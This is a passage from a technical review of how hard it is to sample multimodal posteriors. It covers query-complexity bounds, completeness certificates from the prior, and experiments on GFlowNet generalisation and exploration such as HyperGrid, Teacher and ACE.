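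Suppose L is 1 and M is 100 × d, so the target extends about ten units in each direction and has no features much narrower than one unit. With ε = 0.01, the explicit formula in their theorem gives about 10^14 queries in 20 dimensions and 2 × 10^38 in 50.

He and Zhang also give an algorithm that needs an amount of computation of the same form, with a different constant in the exponent. It divides a large ball into small cubes, scores the centre of each, and uses the scores to estimate Z and the highest density. It then fills in the deepest valleys so that a standard sampler can cross them. The two assumptions therefore make a guarantee possible, but any algorithm that provides it needs computation exponential in the number of dimensions.

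On smooth targets, the best point can be even harder to find than the bulk of the probability. A bump that contains the best point can be small, because it need only be slightly higher than its surroundings. A bump that holds a noticeable share of the probability must rise much higher, because a small ball in many dimensions has very little volume. To rise that high within the smoothness limit, it must be about √d times as wide as the first bump, which leaves fewer places it could be. When LM is proportional to d, He and Zhang find that locating the best point can take more work than sampling by a factor that grows faster than exponentially with d.

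### Polynomial cost when the dimension is fixed

*Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (Vacher, Chehab and Korba, 2025) gives an algorithm for which the number of queries, when the number of dimensions is fixed, is polynomial in the other quantities, such as the distance between modes. Standard samplers that follow the gradient with added noise get stuck, so the known bounds on the computation they need grow exponentially with the square of the radius that contains the modes.

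The assumptions are that no peak of the log-density is sharper than some limit β, and that the log-density falls at least quadratically far from the origin, at a rate described by two constants, a and b. Every mixture of Gaussians satisfies both.

The method relies on a process that adds noise to samples from the target until they look like samples from a plain Gaussian. Running this process backwards turns Gaussian samples into samples from the target. Each backward step needs the direction in which the density of the noisy distribution increases. The algorithm estimates this direction by drawing random points and weighting them by their scores. The estimate is a ratio of two weighted sums, so Z cancels. Noise blurs the modes together, so a sample can move towards any of them without crossing a region of low density.

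The algorithm has a single accuracy setting, ε, and uses d × ε^(−2(d+2)) queries. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the expected forward KL is then at most

ε × β^(d+3) × (b + d) / a²

With ε = 0.1, the number of queries is 2 × 10^8 in two dimensions and 10^25 in ten. In a two-dimensional test with 16 Gaussians, the algorithm found all 16 modes in about a minute on a local computer. A gradient-following sampler that ran for about the same time missed modes, as did an earlier reverse-noise method that ran for over an hour.

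The algorithm runs without a, b or β as inputs, but its error bound contains all three, so a user who does not know them cannot tell how small ε has to be. The samples approach the target as the budget grows, but the user cannot learn from the queries alone that they are close enough. The result is therefore compatible with Xu's, which concerns certificates for targets where no such limits are known.

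### Lists and grids

The simplest guarantee comes from scoring every graph, which gives the exact value of Z and the exact posterior. There are 29,281 causal graphs on five variables and about 1.1 billion on seven, so a computer that scored a billion graphs a second could finish the seven-variable case in about a second. This works in principle for any number of variables, but it soon takes too long to be practical as variables are added.

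A finite search cannot query every point in a continuous space, but a known limit on the log-score's slope lets it bound the values at the points it skips. If the log-score changes by at most K per unit of distance, a point at distance h from a query can exceed the value found there by at most K × h. A grid fine enough to put every point within h of a query therefore guarantees that the log-score is nowhere more than K × h above the highest value found.

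Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, calculate how many queries it takes to find a point within ε of the best and prove that it is. The number is nearly proportional to the integral, over the whole space, of

1 / (gap + ε)^d

where the gap is how far each point's value lies below the best. Poor regions need fewer queries, because their values would have to rise a long way to matter. In two dimensions with ε = 0.1, a region that lies 10 below the best needs about 10,000 times fewer queries per unit of area than the region around the best point. The integral can still grow exponentially with d.

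Estimating Z takes a similar amount of computation. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2012) proves that the number of function values needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension, even for functions with any fixed number of well-behaved derivatives.

For causal graphs, the rough equivalent of a slope limit is the largest change in score that adding or removing one arrow can cause. In the earlier example, a single change could lower the score by a factor of 100,000. If that were the largest possible effect, scoring one graph would limit each of its neighbours to 100,000 times that score. A 10-variable graph has at most about 90 neighbours, so each query could rule out at most about 90 of the 10^18 graphs.

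### A certificate from the prior

Equations and programs can be arbitrarily long, so no search can score all of them. But if their prior probabilities add up to 1, the theories left over can contribute only so much. Let U be the total prior probability of the theories that the search has not examined, and let P_max be the highest likelihood that any theory could have. Then

missing score = sum over unexamined theories of (prior × likelihood) ≤ U × P_max

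share of the posterior missed ≤ (U × P_max) / (score found + U × P_max)

Suppose the best theory found takes 20 bits to write down, giving it a prior of 2^-20, and has a likelihood of 2^-40. Its score is then 2^-60, and the other theories found add little. To certify that the search has found 99% of the posterior, U × P_max must be below 2^-60 / 99, or about 2^-66.6. If an unexamined theory could have a likelihood of 1, U must be below about 2^-67. If noise is known to limit the likelihood to 2^-40, for example because the data include 40 readings that every theory must treat as fair coin flips, U need only be below about 2^-27.

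How much searching this takes depends on how the prior is spread over long theories. In one simple code, a marker after each bit shows whether the theory continues. This code gives 2^k theories of length 2k bits, with a total prior of 2^-k. The table shows how many theories a search must score, shortest first, to certify each goal.

| What the search certifies | Likelihood could reach 1 | Likelihood at most 2^-40 |
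|---|---|---|
| No theory scores higher than the best one found | 1.1 × 10^9 | about 1,000 |
| No unexamined theory has 1% of the posterior | 1.7 × 10^10 | about 16,000 |
| The search has found 99% of the posterior | 3 × 10^20 | 2.7 × 10^8 |

At a billion theories checked per second, certifying 99% of the posterior takes about 9,000 years without the noise limit and 0.3 seconds with it. Proving that no theory beats the best one found takes only about a second even without the limit, because the prior caps the score of each long theory separately. No theory longer than 66 bits can matter on its own, but there are so many that together they could outweigh the best theory. That would require an enormous number of them to predict the data almost perfectly, which is implausible, but the certificate does not rule it out.

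The noise limit helps less when the data contain random errors. Suppose there are 263 yes-or-no readings, each wrong with probability 0.1. A theory that matched every reading would have a likelihood of 0.9^263, or about 2^-40. The true theory will typically disagree with about 26 readings, so its likelihood will be about 2^-122. An unexamined theory might also predict the errors, so U must be smaller by a further factor of 2^82. For real-valued measurements, the likelihood is a density and can exceed 1. If each theory can specify its own noise level, the likelihood has no upper limit and the certificate fails.

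Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, compute a certificate of this kind automatically. Their programs make random choices and reject any run that contradicts the data, so each run has a likelihood of 0 or 1. The method follows each loop for a fixed number of iterations, then uses the total probability of the unfinished runs, which they call the residual mass, to bound the posterior above and below.

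Zaiser and colleagues ask how many throws it took someone to roll a 6 with a die, given that every throw, including the last, was even. At the depth used in their worked example, the residual mass is 1/9. The posterior probability that it took one throw then lies between 1/2 and 5/4, and the upper bound is useless because it exceeds 1. Each further round divides the residual mass by three. After seven more rounds the bounds are 0.6665 and 0.6670, on either side of the true value of 2/3. Zaiser and colleagues also describe a case in which earlier bounds of this type exposed wrong results from Pyro, a widely used inference tool.

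### Programs whose likelihood cannot be computed

The certificate requires the likelihood of every theory that the search examines. If theories can be arbitrary programs, some of these likelihoods may be uncomputable. For example, a theory could be a program that flips coins as it runs and may eventually print a dataset. Its likelihood is the probability that it prints the observed data. Running the program for longer, with more sequences of flips, can raise a lower bound on this probability. But some runs will still be unfinished, and no general method can tell whether they will ever print the data.

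*Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (2014) proves that an algorithm can list all the lower bounds on a probabilistic program's expected result, but that no algorithm can list all the upper bounds. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) derives similar results from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops (the halting problem).

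The same difficulty affects Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that weights every program according to its length. An algorithm can approximate its prior from below, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that this is impossible for the conditional probabilities used in prediction. These are ratios, and the estimates of their numerators and denominators both rise as the computation continues, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that an algorithm can still converge to the right value, but may not get closer at each step. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) also notes that there is no guarantee the next approximation will be better than the current one. A theory's posterior probability is the same kind of ratio, its score divided by Z.

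The certificate remains valid if the search counts unfinished programs as unexamined, but it may never become useful. If programs that run forever hold 1% of the prior, U can never fall below 0.01, and the example above requires U to be below 2^-27 at best. For the same reason, Zaiser and colleagues guarantee convergence of their bounds only for programs that finish with probability 1. A time limit solves the problem by changing the set of theories. Any run that has not printed the data in time counts as a failure, so every likelihood is computable.

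### When the obstacle is cost

No finite search can guarantee completeness when there are infinitely many theories and the searcher cannot bound the total score of the unexamined ones. This can happen because a mode could lie anywhere in an unbounded space, because the likelihood has no known upper limit, or because too much of the prior belongs to programs whose likelihood nobody can bound from above. Even with a good prior certificate, a search cannot guarantee that it has found every mode, however small, while some theories remain unexamined, because one of them could be a tiny mode.

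A finite search can guarantee that it has found 99% of the posterior if the list of theories is finite, if the posterior's slope and extent have known limits, or if the prior is proper and the likelihood is bounded and computable. The remaining obstacle is computing time. For example, there are finitely many causal graphs on 20 variables, and some model families have an exact formula for a graph's score. Scoring every graph would take about 10^55 years, which is impossible in practice, but no theorem rules out a faster method that uses the structure of the scores.

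The query bounds in this section assume that an algorithm learns about the target only by scoring points. Someone who can study the formula behind the scores may do better, but not always. He and Zhang describe a family of Gaussian mixtures, derived from models of magnetism, for which a fast general sampler would imply NP = RP, which most computer scientists believe is false. These results all concern the hardest targets in a class. A posterior whose good theories share recognisable parts can be much easier to search if the generator learns those parts from the modes it has already found.

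## How a learner can guess at modes it has not visited

In the chain of 100 states, nothing the generator learned at one state carried over to the next. A neural network uses the same weights to choose every step of every theory, so training on theory A also changes the probability of theories the generator has never produced. It can raise the probability of a good one such as B. This carry-over, called generalisation, could let a generator find modes with far fewer queries than blind search if the scores follow a pattern the network can learn.

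### Three corners of a grid

Jain and colleagues illustrate the idea with three modes at three of the four points of a grid. A learner that has found these three may look for a fourth at the remaining point. A Markov chain does not, because it uses the score of each proposed theory to decide one move and then discards the score. Jain and colleagues argue that a network could learn from those scores where other modes are likely to be, if the space has enough structure.

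Whether the fourth mode exists depends on how the score combines the parts of a theory. Suppose a theory has two coordinates, x and y, each a whole number from 0 to 9, and its log-score is a sum of one term per coordinate:

log-score(x, y) = a(x) + b(y)

Suppose also that the known modes are at (2, 2), (8, 2) and (2, 8), each with a log-score of 5. These three values fix the fourth:

log-score(8, 8) = log-score(8, 2) + log-score(2, 8) − log-score(2, 2) = 5 + 5 − 5 = 5

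The terms a(2) and b(2) cancel, which leaves a(8) + b(8). This is the height of the fourth mode, so the learner can compute it without scoring that mode.

The guess can fail if the coordinates interact. Suppose the log-score has an extra term of −10 that applies only when both coordinates are 8. The three known modes keep their log-score of 5, but the fourth point drops to −5, so its score is about 22,000 times lower than the additive rule predicts. The learner cannot detect this from the three known points, because their scores are the same with or without the extra term. Parts of a real theory can interact in the same way. Two arrows into the same variable may explain the same variation in it, so a graph with both arrows fits hardly better than a graph with one, and the prior penalises the extra arrow.

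The number of scores a learner needs depends on how many coordinates can interact at once. With ten coordinates of ten values each, there are 10^10 theories. If the log-score is additive, the scores of one starting theory and of the nine alternatives for each coordinate, 91 in total, determine all the others. If every pair of coordinates can interact, the learner needs 3,736 scores. If all ten can interact at once, it has to score every theory, as in the search for a lone peak.

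Causal graphs often have this kind of structure. In the model families with an exact formula, the log-likelihood is usually a sum of one term per variable, and each term depends only on which arrows point into that variable. If the prior has the same form and there are 10 variables, one can score the graph with no arrows and the 5,110 graphs in which arrows point into only one variable, then get the score of any of the 10^18 graphs by addition. Z is harder to calculate, because the ban on loops means that the variables' incoming arrows cannot be chosen independently.

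### Wrong guesses and missing guesses

A generator guesses at an unvisited theory by giving it enough probability to be sampled. Suppose the network has learned to favour the step to x = 8 when y is 2. The same weights may then raise the probability of that step when y is 8, although no training path has gone there. When the generator samples (8, 8), the computer scores it, and the trajectory balance loss on that path shows whether the guess was right.

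A wrong guess therefore takes few samples to correct. Suppose the generator gives each of the four grid points a probability of about a quarter. If the true log-score of (8, 8) is −5 instead of 5, about one sample in four will be (8, 8), with a loss of about 100, so the first batch already contains the evidence needed to correct the mistake.

The opposite error, giving a point too little probability, is the same size but much harder to correct. If a point's true log-score is 5 but the generator gives it the probability suited to a log-score of −5, the point appears about once in 66,000 samples. With the probability suited to −15, it appears about once in 1.5 billion. A generator tests its guess about a point roughly in proportion to the probability it gives that point, so training removes false modes quickly but may never reach real modes to which the generator gives almost no probability.

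This favours generous guessing, within limits. If only one in a million plausible combinations of known parts is good, each discovery requires scoring about a million combinations, and for some theories a single likelihood takes a lot of computing. Guessing from parts also fails when the score depends on a hidden rule about the theory as a whole.

### A benchmark with 72,296 graphs

Measuring how well a network guesses requires the true probabilities of objects it has not trained on. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024) built a problem small enough to provide them. The objects are all the graphs of up to seven nodes in which each node has one of two colours. There are 72,296 of these graphs, so a computer needs only about ten seconds to work out the exact probability that a generator gives to every one.

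They used three scoring functions of increasing difficulty:

- *Counting* depends only on the number of nodes of each colour.
- *Neighbours* depends on how many nodes have an even number of neighbours of the opposite colour.
- *Cliques* favours groups of four nodes that are all connected to one another and of which at least three share a colour.

Atanackovic and Bengio picked a graph of at least six nodes and withheld it from training, together with every graph that the generator could build from it. They repeated this until they had withheld a tenth of the space, in about 35 such families with an average of 272 graphs each. This is a harder test than withholding graphs at random, which would leave close relatives of nearly every withheld graph in the training set. A six-node graph chosen this way never appears in training, even as part of a larger graph. They compare this with drug design,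 where a generator trains on so few of the possible molecules that most large fragments never appear in its training data. They never withheld a graph of five or fewer nodes, so the smaller parts remained available for training.

Atanackovic and Bengio ran an experiment to separate the difficulty of the task from the difficulty of GFlowNet training. They computed the correct probability of every construction step and trained networks to predict these probabilities directly. The networks also predicted them well for withheld graphs, and on most measures they matched the true distribution better than a GFlowNet trained in the usual way with access to the whole space. The comparison somewhat favours these networks, because the correct probability of an early step depends on the scores of everything that can follow it, including withheld graphs. Still, the result suggests that step probabilities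 are regular enough for standard networks to learn, and that part of the difficulty of GFlowNet training is working out which steps contributed to a good score.

### Learning a pattern or memorising a table

A network can fit its training data by learning a pattern or by memorising each case. A standard way to tell which is to compare how fast it fits the original labels and shuffled ones. Shuffling destroys any pattern, so a network that fits the original labels much faster must be using a pattern.

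Atanackovic and Bengio shuffled the scores among the graphs and compared how quickly networks learned with the original and shuffled scores. With the original scores, the error fell steadily from the start. With shuffled scores, it stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, which is typical of memorisation. Networks that had to fit random step probabilities showed the same pattern.

In the intermediate case, which was the most informative, the networks had to fit the correct step probabilities for the shuffled scores. This was harder than with the original scores, but there was no flat stretch. The regularity that survived the shuffling must have come from the construction process. The correct probability of a step depends on the total score of all the graphs that can follow it. A partial graph with many possible completions tends to have a large total whichever scores they receive,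 so a network can predict much of the total from the number of completions.

That regularity makes the step probabilities easier to fit but doesn't help the learner find a mode. After shuffling, a graph's score is unrelated to its structure, so the learner can't use three good graphs to guess a fourth. Only the pattern in the original scores could support such a guess.

### Ranking unseen graphs

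Atanackovic and Bengio then trained GFlowNets offline, on a fixed set of graphs. They repeatedly drew a training graph at random, took it apart at random to obtain a path, and applied the loss to that path. They used Spearman rank correlation to measure how well the ranking of the withheld graphs by the GFlowNets' probabilities matched their ranking by true score. The correlation is 1 when the rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. For comparison, they trained an ordinary supervised network on the same graphs to predict scores.

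The table shows the results for trajectory balance. The last three rows give the average position of the highest-scoring withheld graphs in the model's ranking of all withheld graphs, counting from 0.

| Measure on withheld graphs | Cliques | Neighbours | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all graphs: GFlowNet | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Correlation, all graphs: supervised network | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
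| Correlation, top 100: GFlowNet | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Correlation, top 100: supervised network | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Average position of the best graphs: perfect ranking | 7 | 23.5 | 3 |
| Average position of the best graphs: GFlowNet | 18.1 | 43.4 | 62.7 |
| Average position of the best graphs: supervised network | 21.5 | 23.5 | 3.0 |

The GFlowNets separated good unseen graphs from bad ones almost as well as the supervised networks did, but they were less reliable among the best graphs, which matter most for finding modes. Their 0.24 for counting is less bad than it looks, because the supervised network ranked the very best graphs perfectly and still scored only 0.44 on the same measure, probably because many of the top 100 have tied scores. But the GFlowNets also placed the seven best counting graphs at an average position of about 63 instead of 3, which would still be close enough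 for a search that scores the first few hundred candidates.

### Correct order and wrong total

A good ranking does not tell us how much probability the unseen graphs receive in total. Offline training leaves this total undetermined, as theory B shows. Suppose a GFlowNet trains offline on paths to every theory except B, and write Z' for the constant it fits. The other theories have a total score of 0.006. The loss is zero on every training path whenever each of those theories has probability score / Z', which leaves B with

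probability of B = 1 − 0.006 / Z'

If Z' is 0.006, B gets nothing. If Z' is 0.01, B gets its correct share of 0.4, and if Z' is 0.06, it gets 0.9. The training loss is zero in all three cases.

In the experiments, the GFlowNets erred towards large values of Z'. The training graphs received little of the total probability. A few unseen graphs received too much, and most of the excess went to high-scoring ones. Surprisingly, the excess grew with the training set. On-policy training would correct this kind of error quickly, but not the case in which B gets no probability.

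Atanackovic and Bengio also varied how far the training paths departed from the generator's own. On cliques and neighbours, even a small share of paths from a generator that spread its samples evenly over all graphs could make the final distribution less accurate. In the published version, they call this sensitivity to off-policy training surprising (Atanackovic and Bengio, 2025). The network's implied scores became more accurate at the same time, and in the offline tests they remained reasonable for withheld graphs even when the probabilities were far off. On grids and bit sequences, offline training reproduced the distribution well. So on some tasks, paths from elsewhere, which training needs in order to reach theories like B, can make the generator less accurate on the theories it already covers.

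The study did not test generalisation during ordinary online training, in which the generator chooses its own paths. If a space is small enough to check exactly, the generator can also explore all of it, so testing generalisation requires hiding part of the space. This means discarding every training path that enters the hidden part, which also removes the correction a wrong guess would normally receive.

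### Hidden cells and longer objects

Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*. Their generator starts at the corner of a grid and increases one coordinate at a time until it stops. Nine regions of the grid have high scores, and the rest score close to zero. Krichel and colleagues hid about three quarters of the cells at random, on grids from 8 by 8 to 30 by 30. The generator drew its own paths, but training excluded every path that passed through a hidden cell. They then compared the generator's distribution with the true one over the whole grid.

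A loss called detailed balance filled in the hidden cells slightly better than trajectory balance. Detailed balance checks each step separately instead of the whole path, so the learner must also learn the total score that lies beyond each partial object. Krichel and colleagues suggest this explains the difference, but leave testing the idea to future work. A variant that also used the scores of partial objects did better still, but such scores are not available in most real problems.

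Cells hidden at random usually have visible neighbours, so a network can fill them in by interpolation. Krichel and colleagues simulated a missed mode more closely by hiding all objects above a certain length, which removed entire modes from training. When they hid objects longer than 7 steps, the trained generator put modes in the right places in the hidden part of the grid. When they hid objects longer than 12 steps, it did less well and failed mainly where a coordinate was 14 or 15.

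The additive example suggests why. An object of at most 12 steps cannot have a coordinate of 14, so training gave the network no information about a(14) or b(14). On an 8-by-8 grid, objects of up to 7 steps include every coordinate value from 0 to 7, so the hidden modes only combine familiar values in new ways. The grid result is encouraging for theories that recombine known parts, but it gives little reason to expect a generator to find a mode that depends on a part it has never used.

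### Nine tenths of the space and one missing item

*Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the learner fails because one item is missing from training, even though the log-score is additive. The generator builds a set by choosing a fixed number of items from a list. Each item has a value, and a set's log-score is the sum of its items' values. Training excludes only the sets that contain item 1.

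The GFlowNet failed to learn the right distribution when its training paths were drawn from 90.62% of all possible sets. It succeeded when it occasionally took random steps, and so sometimes included item 1. The first GFlowNet lacked only one number, the value of item 1, which could not be inferred from the training sets.

The fraction of the space that training covers can therefore be misleading. Of all sets of 3 items chosen from 32, 9.4% contain item 1, so a generator that never uses item 1 still covers 90.6% of the sets. In the experiment, all the values were between 0 and 1, which limited how much probability the missing sets could hold. If item 1 had a value of 10 and every other item had a value of 0, the sets containing item 1 would hold 99.96% of the probability.

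Da Silva and colleagues give a bound that reflects this. Up to constants, the total variation distance between the generator's distribution and the target is at most

√( (1 + χ²) × average squared error )

The average squared error compares the generator's path probabilities with the correct ones, over paths that end in training objects. χ² measures how far the distribution of training objects is from uniform. If no training object contains item 1, χ² is infinite and the bound is uninformative. If one training object in a thousand contains item 1, and all objects containing it are equally likely, 1 + χ² is only about 10. A little random exploration is enough here because one random step can add item 1.

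### What the generalisation bounds assume

A generalisation bound limits a model's average error on new cases, given its error on the training cases. Da Silva and colleagues computed the first such bounds for GFlowNets that were tight enough to be informative. Their error measure rescales the generator's probabilities and the true scores so that each adds up to 1 within a batch of finished objects, which avoids the need for Z. The error is the total variation distance between the two, which lies between 0 and 1.

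The experiments used 30,000 sampled paths for each of four tasks, which included building sets and designing DNA sequences. The method trains a distribution of networks and adds a penalty for how far it moves from a starting distribution. The starting distribution was fitted to 60% of the paths, and the other 40% were used to calculate the guarantee. The guarantee was clearly below the trivial limit of 1 in all four tasks.

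The guarantee assumes that all the paths come independently from one fixed distribution, and it covers new batches from that distribution. If a generator has trained only on sets without item 1, every batch the guarantee covers also consists of such sets. The generator could rank them perfectly, and the guaranteed error could be close to zero, even though the generator missed most of the target's probability. The bound protects against memorising the training paths, which is a different failure from missing a mode.

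Another of their theorems does bound the forward KL between the target and the generator, but it assumes that the training paths come from the target distribution, and the lack of such samples is what causes the problem. The theorem still shows what makes learning hard. Its error term grows with the length of the paths and the number of options at each step, and it is larger for sharply peaked targets. Da Silva and colleagues respond by splitting the construction process among several smaller GFlowNets and using another to allocate probability among them. Each region then has its own training paths, so less depends on guessing.

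Krichel and colleagues prove a bound for paths that the generator draws itself. If the loss on any path is at most M, then

average loss on the target's paths ≤ (M / √2) × (average loss on the generator's paths)^(1/4) + average loss on the generator's paths

This result assumes that Z is known, so it does not rule out a missed mode with zero training loss when Z is fitted. The generator that never produces B had a loss of zero because it fitted a constant of 0.006. With Z held at its true value of 0.01, the two sides of the trajectory balance equation would no longer agree, and every path the generator draws would have a loss of about 0.26. If B turns up once in a million samples, M is about 166 and the bound is about 84, while the true average loss on the target's paths is about 67. The bound is fairly accurate here, but it relies on Z, which is what makes the posterior intractable.

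Hu and colleagues note that *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025), which also studies how many samples training needs, analyses losses other than the squared log-ratio that GFlowNets use in practice. They also caution that good coverage alone does not justify treating the average loss on a finite sample as the true average.

### Patterns that the network can express

Even when training has included every part, the network needs an architecture that generalises correctly from one combination to another. In the grid example, a network that adds one output for x to one output for y would predict the score of (8, 8) exactly. A table with a separate entry for each point could represent the same scores, but its entry for (8, 8) would keep its starting value until training reached that point. Hu and colleagues prove that with such a table, any error on the training paths affects the gradient.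 Training can therefore correct those errors, but the table still cannot predict scores at points training has not reached.

Neural networks lie between these extremes. Hu and colleagues note that some changes to a network's weights do not immediately affect its training paths but may alter its behaviour elsewhere. Networks that fit the visited theories equally well can give very different probabilities to an unvisited one. The network that training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training method.

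Some architectures cannot represent the right answer. A standard graph network describes each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. If all nodes start with the same features, the network cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node in both has two identical neighbours. A generator built on such a network must treat the two graphs alike, even if one leads to a mode and the other does not.

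*Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) proves that attaching random numbers to the nodes removes this kind of limit. For graphs built one edge at a time, some network of this type can then approximate any target distribution as closely as desired, with high probability over the random numbers. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) addresses a different limitation, that of samplers that choose each step from the current partial object alone. It proposes letting the choice depend on the path taken so far. Both approaches widen the range of distributions a generator can represent, but that range also includes distributions that leave out B, so a more expressive network does not necessarily guess better.

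The pattern in the scores also has to suit the operations the network performs easily. For their graph benchmark, Atanackovic and Bengio modified a standard architecture so that each layer also summed information over a node's neighbours, because they found that this helped on tasks that required counting. They knew the scoring rules and could see that counting mattered. With a posterior over scientific theories, the designer usually has to choose an architecture without knowing what the good theories have in common.

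## Experiments on targets whose modes are known

Measuring how many modes a generator has missed requires knowing how many exist. Nobody knows this for a posterior over real theories, because a complete list of its modes would already solve the problem. Researchers therefore build artificial targets with modes at locations set by a formula. They can then count how many modes a generator reaches and, on the simpler targets, calculate the normalising constant Z and the exact probability of each mode. The drawback is that the designer also chooses how far apart the modes are, how much probability they hold, and whether finding some of them helps a generator find the others.

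### HyperGrid

The usual test of this kind for GFlowNets is HyperGrid, a grid with d dimensions and H positions along each. The generator starts with all coordinates at zero. At each step it either raises one coordinate by one or stops, and the score depends only on where it stops.

The standard scoring rule gives every point a small base score, a bonus if all its coordinates lie near the ends of their ranges, and a larger second bonus if they all lie in a narrow band just inside the ends. Younis and colleagues use ten dimensions with ten positions each, a base score of 0.01 and bonuses of 0.5 and 2. The narrow band consists of positions 1 and 8, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 modes, each with a score of 2.51. To raise a coordinate from 1 to 8, the generator must pass through positions 3 to 6, where stopping scores only 0.01 whatever the other coordinates are. A generator that has learned to stop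 near the start therefore seldom finds the modes farther out.

The base score is small, but over 10^10 points it adds up to 10^8, which is most of Z (about 1.3 × 10^8). The 1,024 modes together hold about 0.002% of the probability, so a generator that sampled the target exactly would produce a mode about once in 51,000 samples. Other versions of HyperGrid set the base score so low that the modes hold nearly all the probability.

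### Four modes found at different times

In *GFlowState*, Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) present a program that displays what a GFlowNet samples during training. For one demonstration, they recorded 10,000 training iterations on a 20-by-20 grid with one mode near each corner. The generator started in the bottom-left corner and had found only the mode nearest to it until around iteration 4,500, when it found the top-right mode. It found the other two around iteration 5,000.

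The top-right mode is the farthest from the start, but the generator found it before the two nearer ones. A likely reason is that raising both coordinates about equally often moves the generator along the diagonal to the top right. To reach either of the other corners, it has to raise one coordinate many times and the other hardly at all.

The program's ranking of the best objects found so far barely changed for thousands of iterations, then changed abruptly when points from the new modes replaced those at the top. The researcher who analysed the run said that such sudden discoveries are common in GFlowNet training. Locating them previously required loading saved copies of the network one by one and inspecting their samples. After the discoveries, the steps leading to the bottom-left mode became less probable, as they should when a generator must divide its samples among four modes.

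The loss was highest in the centre of the grid, where scores are low and the generator seldom samples. A search guided only by high loss would have spent much of its time there.

### A teacher that samples where the loss is high

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, train a second generator to find paths on which the first one does badly. They call the first generator the Student and the second the Teacher. To keep the Teacher out of worthless regions, they define its score for an object as:

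Teacher's score = [ε + (1 + C × shortage) × Student's loss] × score^α

The loss is the Student's trajectory balance loss on a path to the object. The shortage term is 1 if the Student takes that path too rarely and 0 if it takes it too often. With C set to 19, a shortage counts twenty times as much as an excess of the same size. The last factor, the original score raised to a power α, makes the Teacher sample places like the centre of the grid less often. The small constant ε keeps the bracket above zero. In the earlier example, a Student that produces theory B once in a million samples has a loss of about 180 on a path to B, which counts as 3,600 in the Teacher's bracket.

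Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws paths from the Student, from the Teacher or from a store of past objects.
2. It scores the finished objects and computes the Student's loss on each path.
3. It updates the Student with the ordinary trajectory balance loss.
4. It updates the Teacher with the same kind of loss, using the Teacher's score in place of the original one.
5. It adds the new objects to the store.

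A store can replay only objects that training has already reached, but the Teacher can also propose new objects that resemble known high-loss ones, because it is a neural network.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a version of HyperGrid with a decoy. The score is 2 at the modes, 0.1 in a central region, and 0.00001 everywhere else. The table gives the average number of modes found over five runs. The distance columns measure how far the generator's samples are from the target distribution, so lower is better. The two grids use different units for distance, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

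| Training method | Modes found, 256 × 256 grid | Distance | Modes found, 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 grid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 734 | 1.74 | 17 | 1.635 |
| Some random steps | 673 | 1.75 | 24 | 1.634 |
| Replay of high-scoring objects | 2,165 | 1.55 | 120 | 1.648 |
| Replay of high-loss objects | 2,055 | 1.71 | 47 | 1.639 |
| Teacher | 2,453 | 0.94 | 247 | 1.634 |

The Teacher found the most modes on both grids, while random steps hardly helped. Replaying high-scoring objects worked better on the grids than replaying high-loss ones. The opposite was true on the largest of four chemical and biological tasks, designing RNA sequences 14 letters long, where Kim and colleagues conclude that loss is the more useful guide.

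### A sampler that avoids what the first one covers

In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that a Teacher can waste samples on regions the Student already handles well. The Teacher's score multiplies a network's error by the original score, two quantities with no common scale, so the Teacher can keep sampling a region where the original score is very high even after the error there has become small. Their method, Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), draws an explicit boundary around the covered regions.

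A generator's fitted constant and path probabilities imply a score for each object. ACE calls an object over-allocated if this implied score is at least some fraction of the true score. That fraction is 0.2 in several of the experiments. A second generator, the explorer, must give over-allocated objects no probability and sample the rest in proportion to their scores, or to a power of them. Its loss on a path is:

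explorer's loss = [log(r + c)]²

Here r is the ratio that trajectory balance pushes towards 1, calculated for the explorer, and c is 1 for over-allocated objects and 0 for all others. The loss is the ordinary trajectory balance loss when c is 0. When c is 1, it reaches zero only if r is zero, which drives the explorer away from over-allocated objects.

Suppose the main generator has learned everything except theory B, so its fitted constant is 0.006. An explorer that has learned its task samples only B, and its constant is 0.004. When training the main generator, ACE weights each generator's paths by its share of the two constants' sum, which gives 0.006 / 0.01 = 60% to the main generator's paths and 40% to the explorer's. Once the main generator's implied score for B reaches a fifth of the true score, B becomes over-allocated and the explorer stops sampling it. By then B makes up more than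 a tenth of the main generator's own samples, so the main generator can correct the remaining error without the explorer.

This example starts after the explorer has found B. Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that if both generators have collapsed onto the same set of objects, the explorer's average gradient points out of that set. However, the gradient may be tiny. If the explorer gives everything outside the set a total probability w, and training adjusts w through a sigmoid as in the earlier example, the gradient is about 0.69 × w, or about 0.0000007 when w is one in a million. The explorer's first visit to B therefore still depends on luck, on the random steps that ACE mixes into its paths, or on generalisation.

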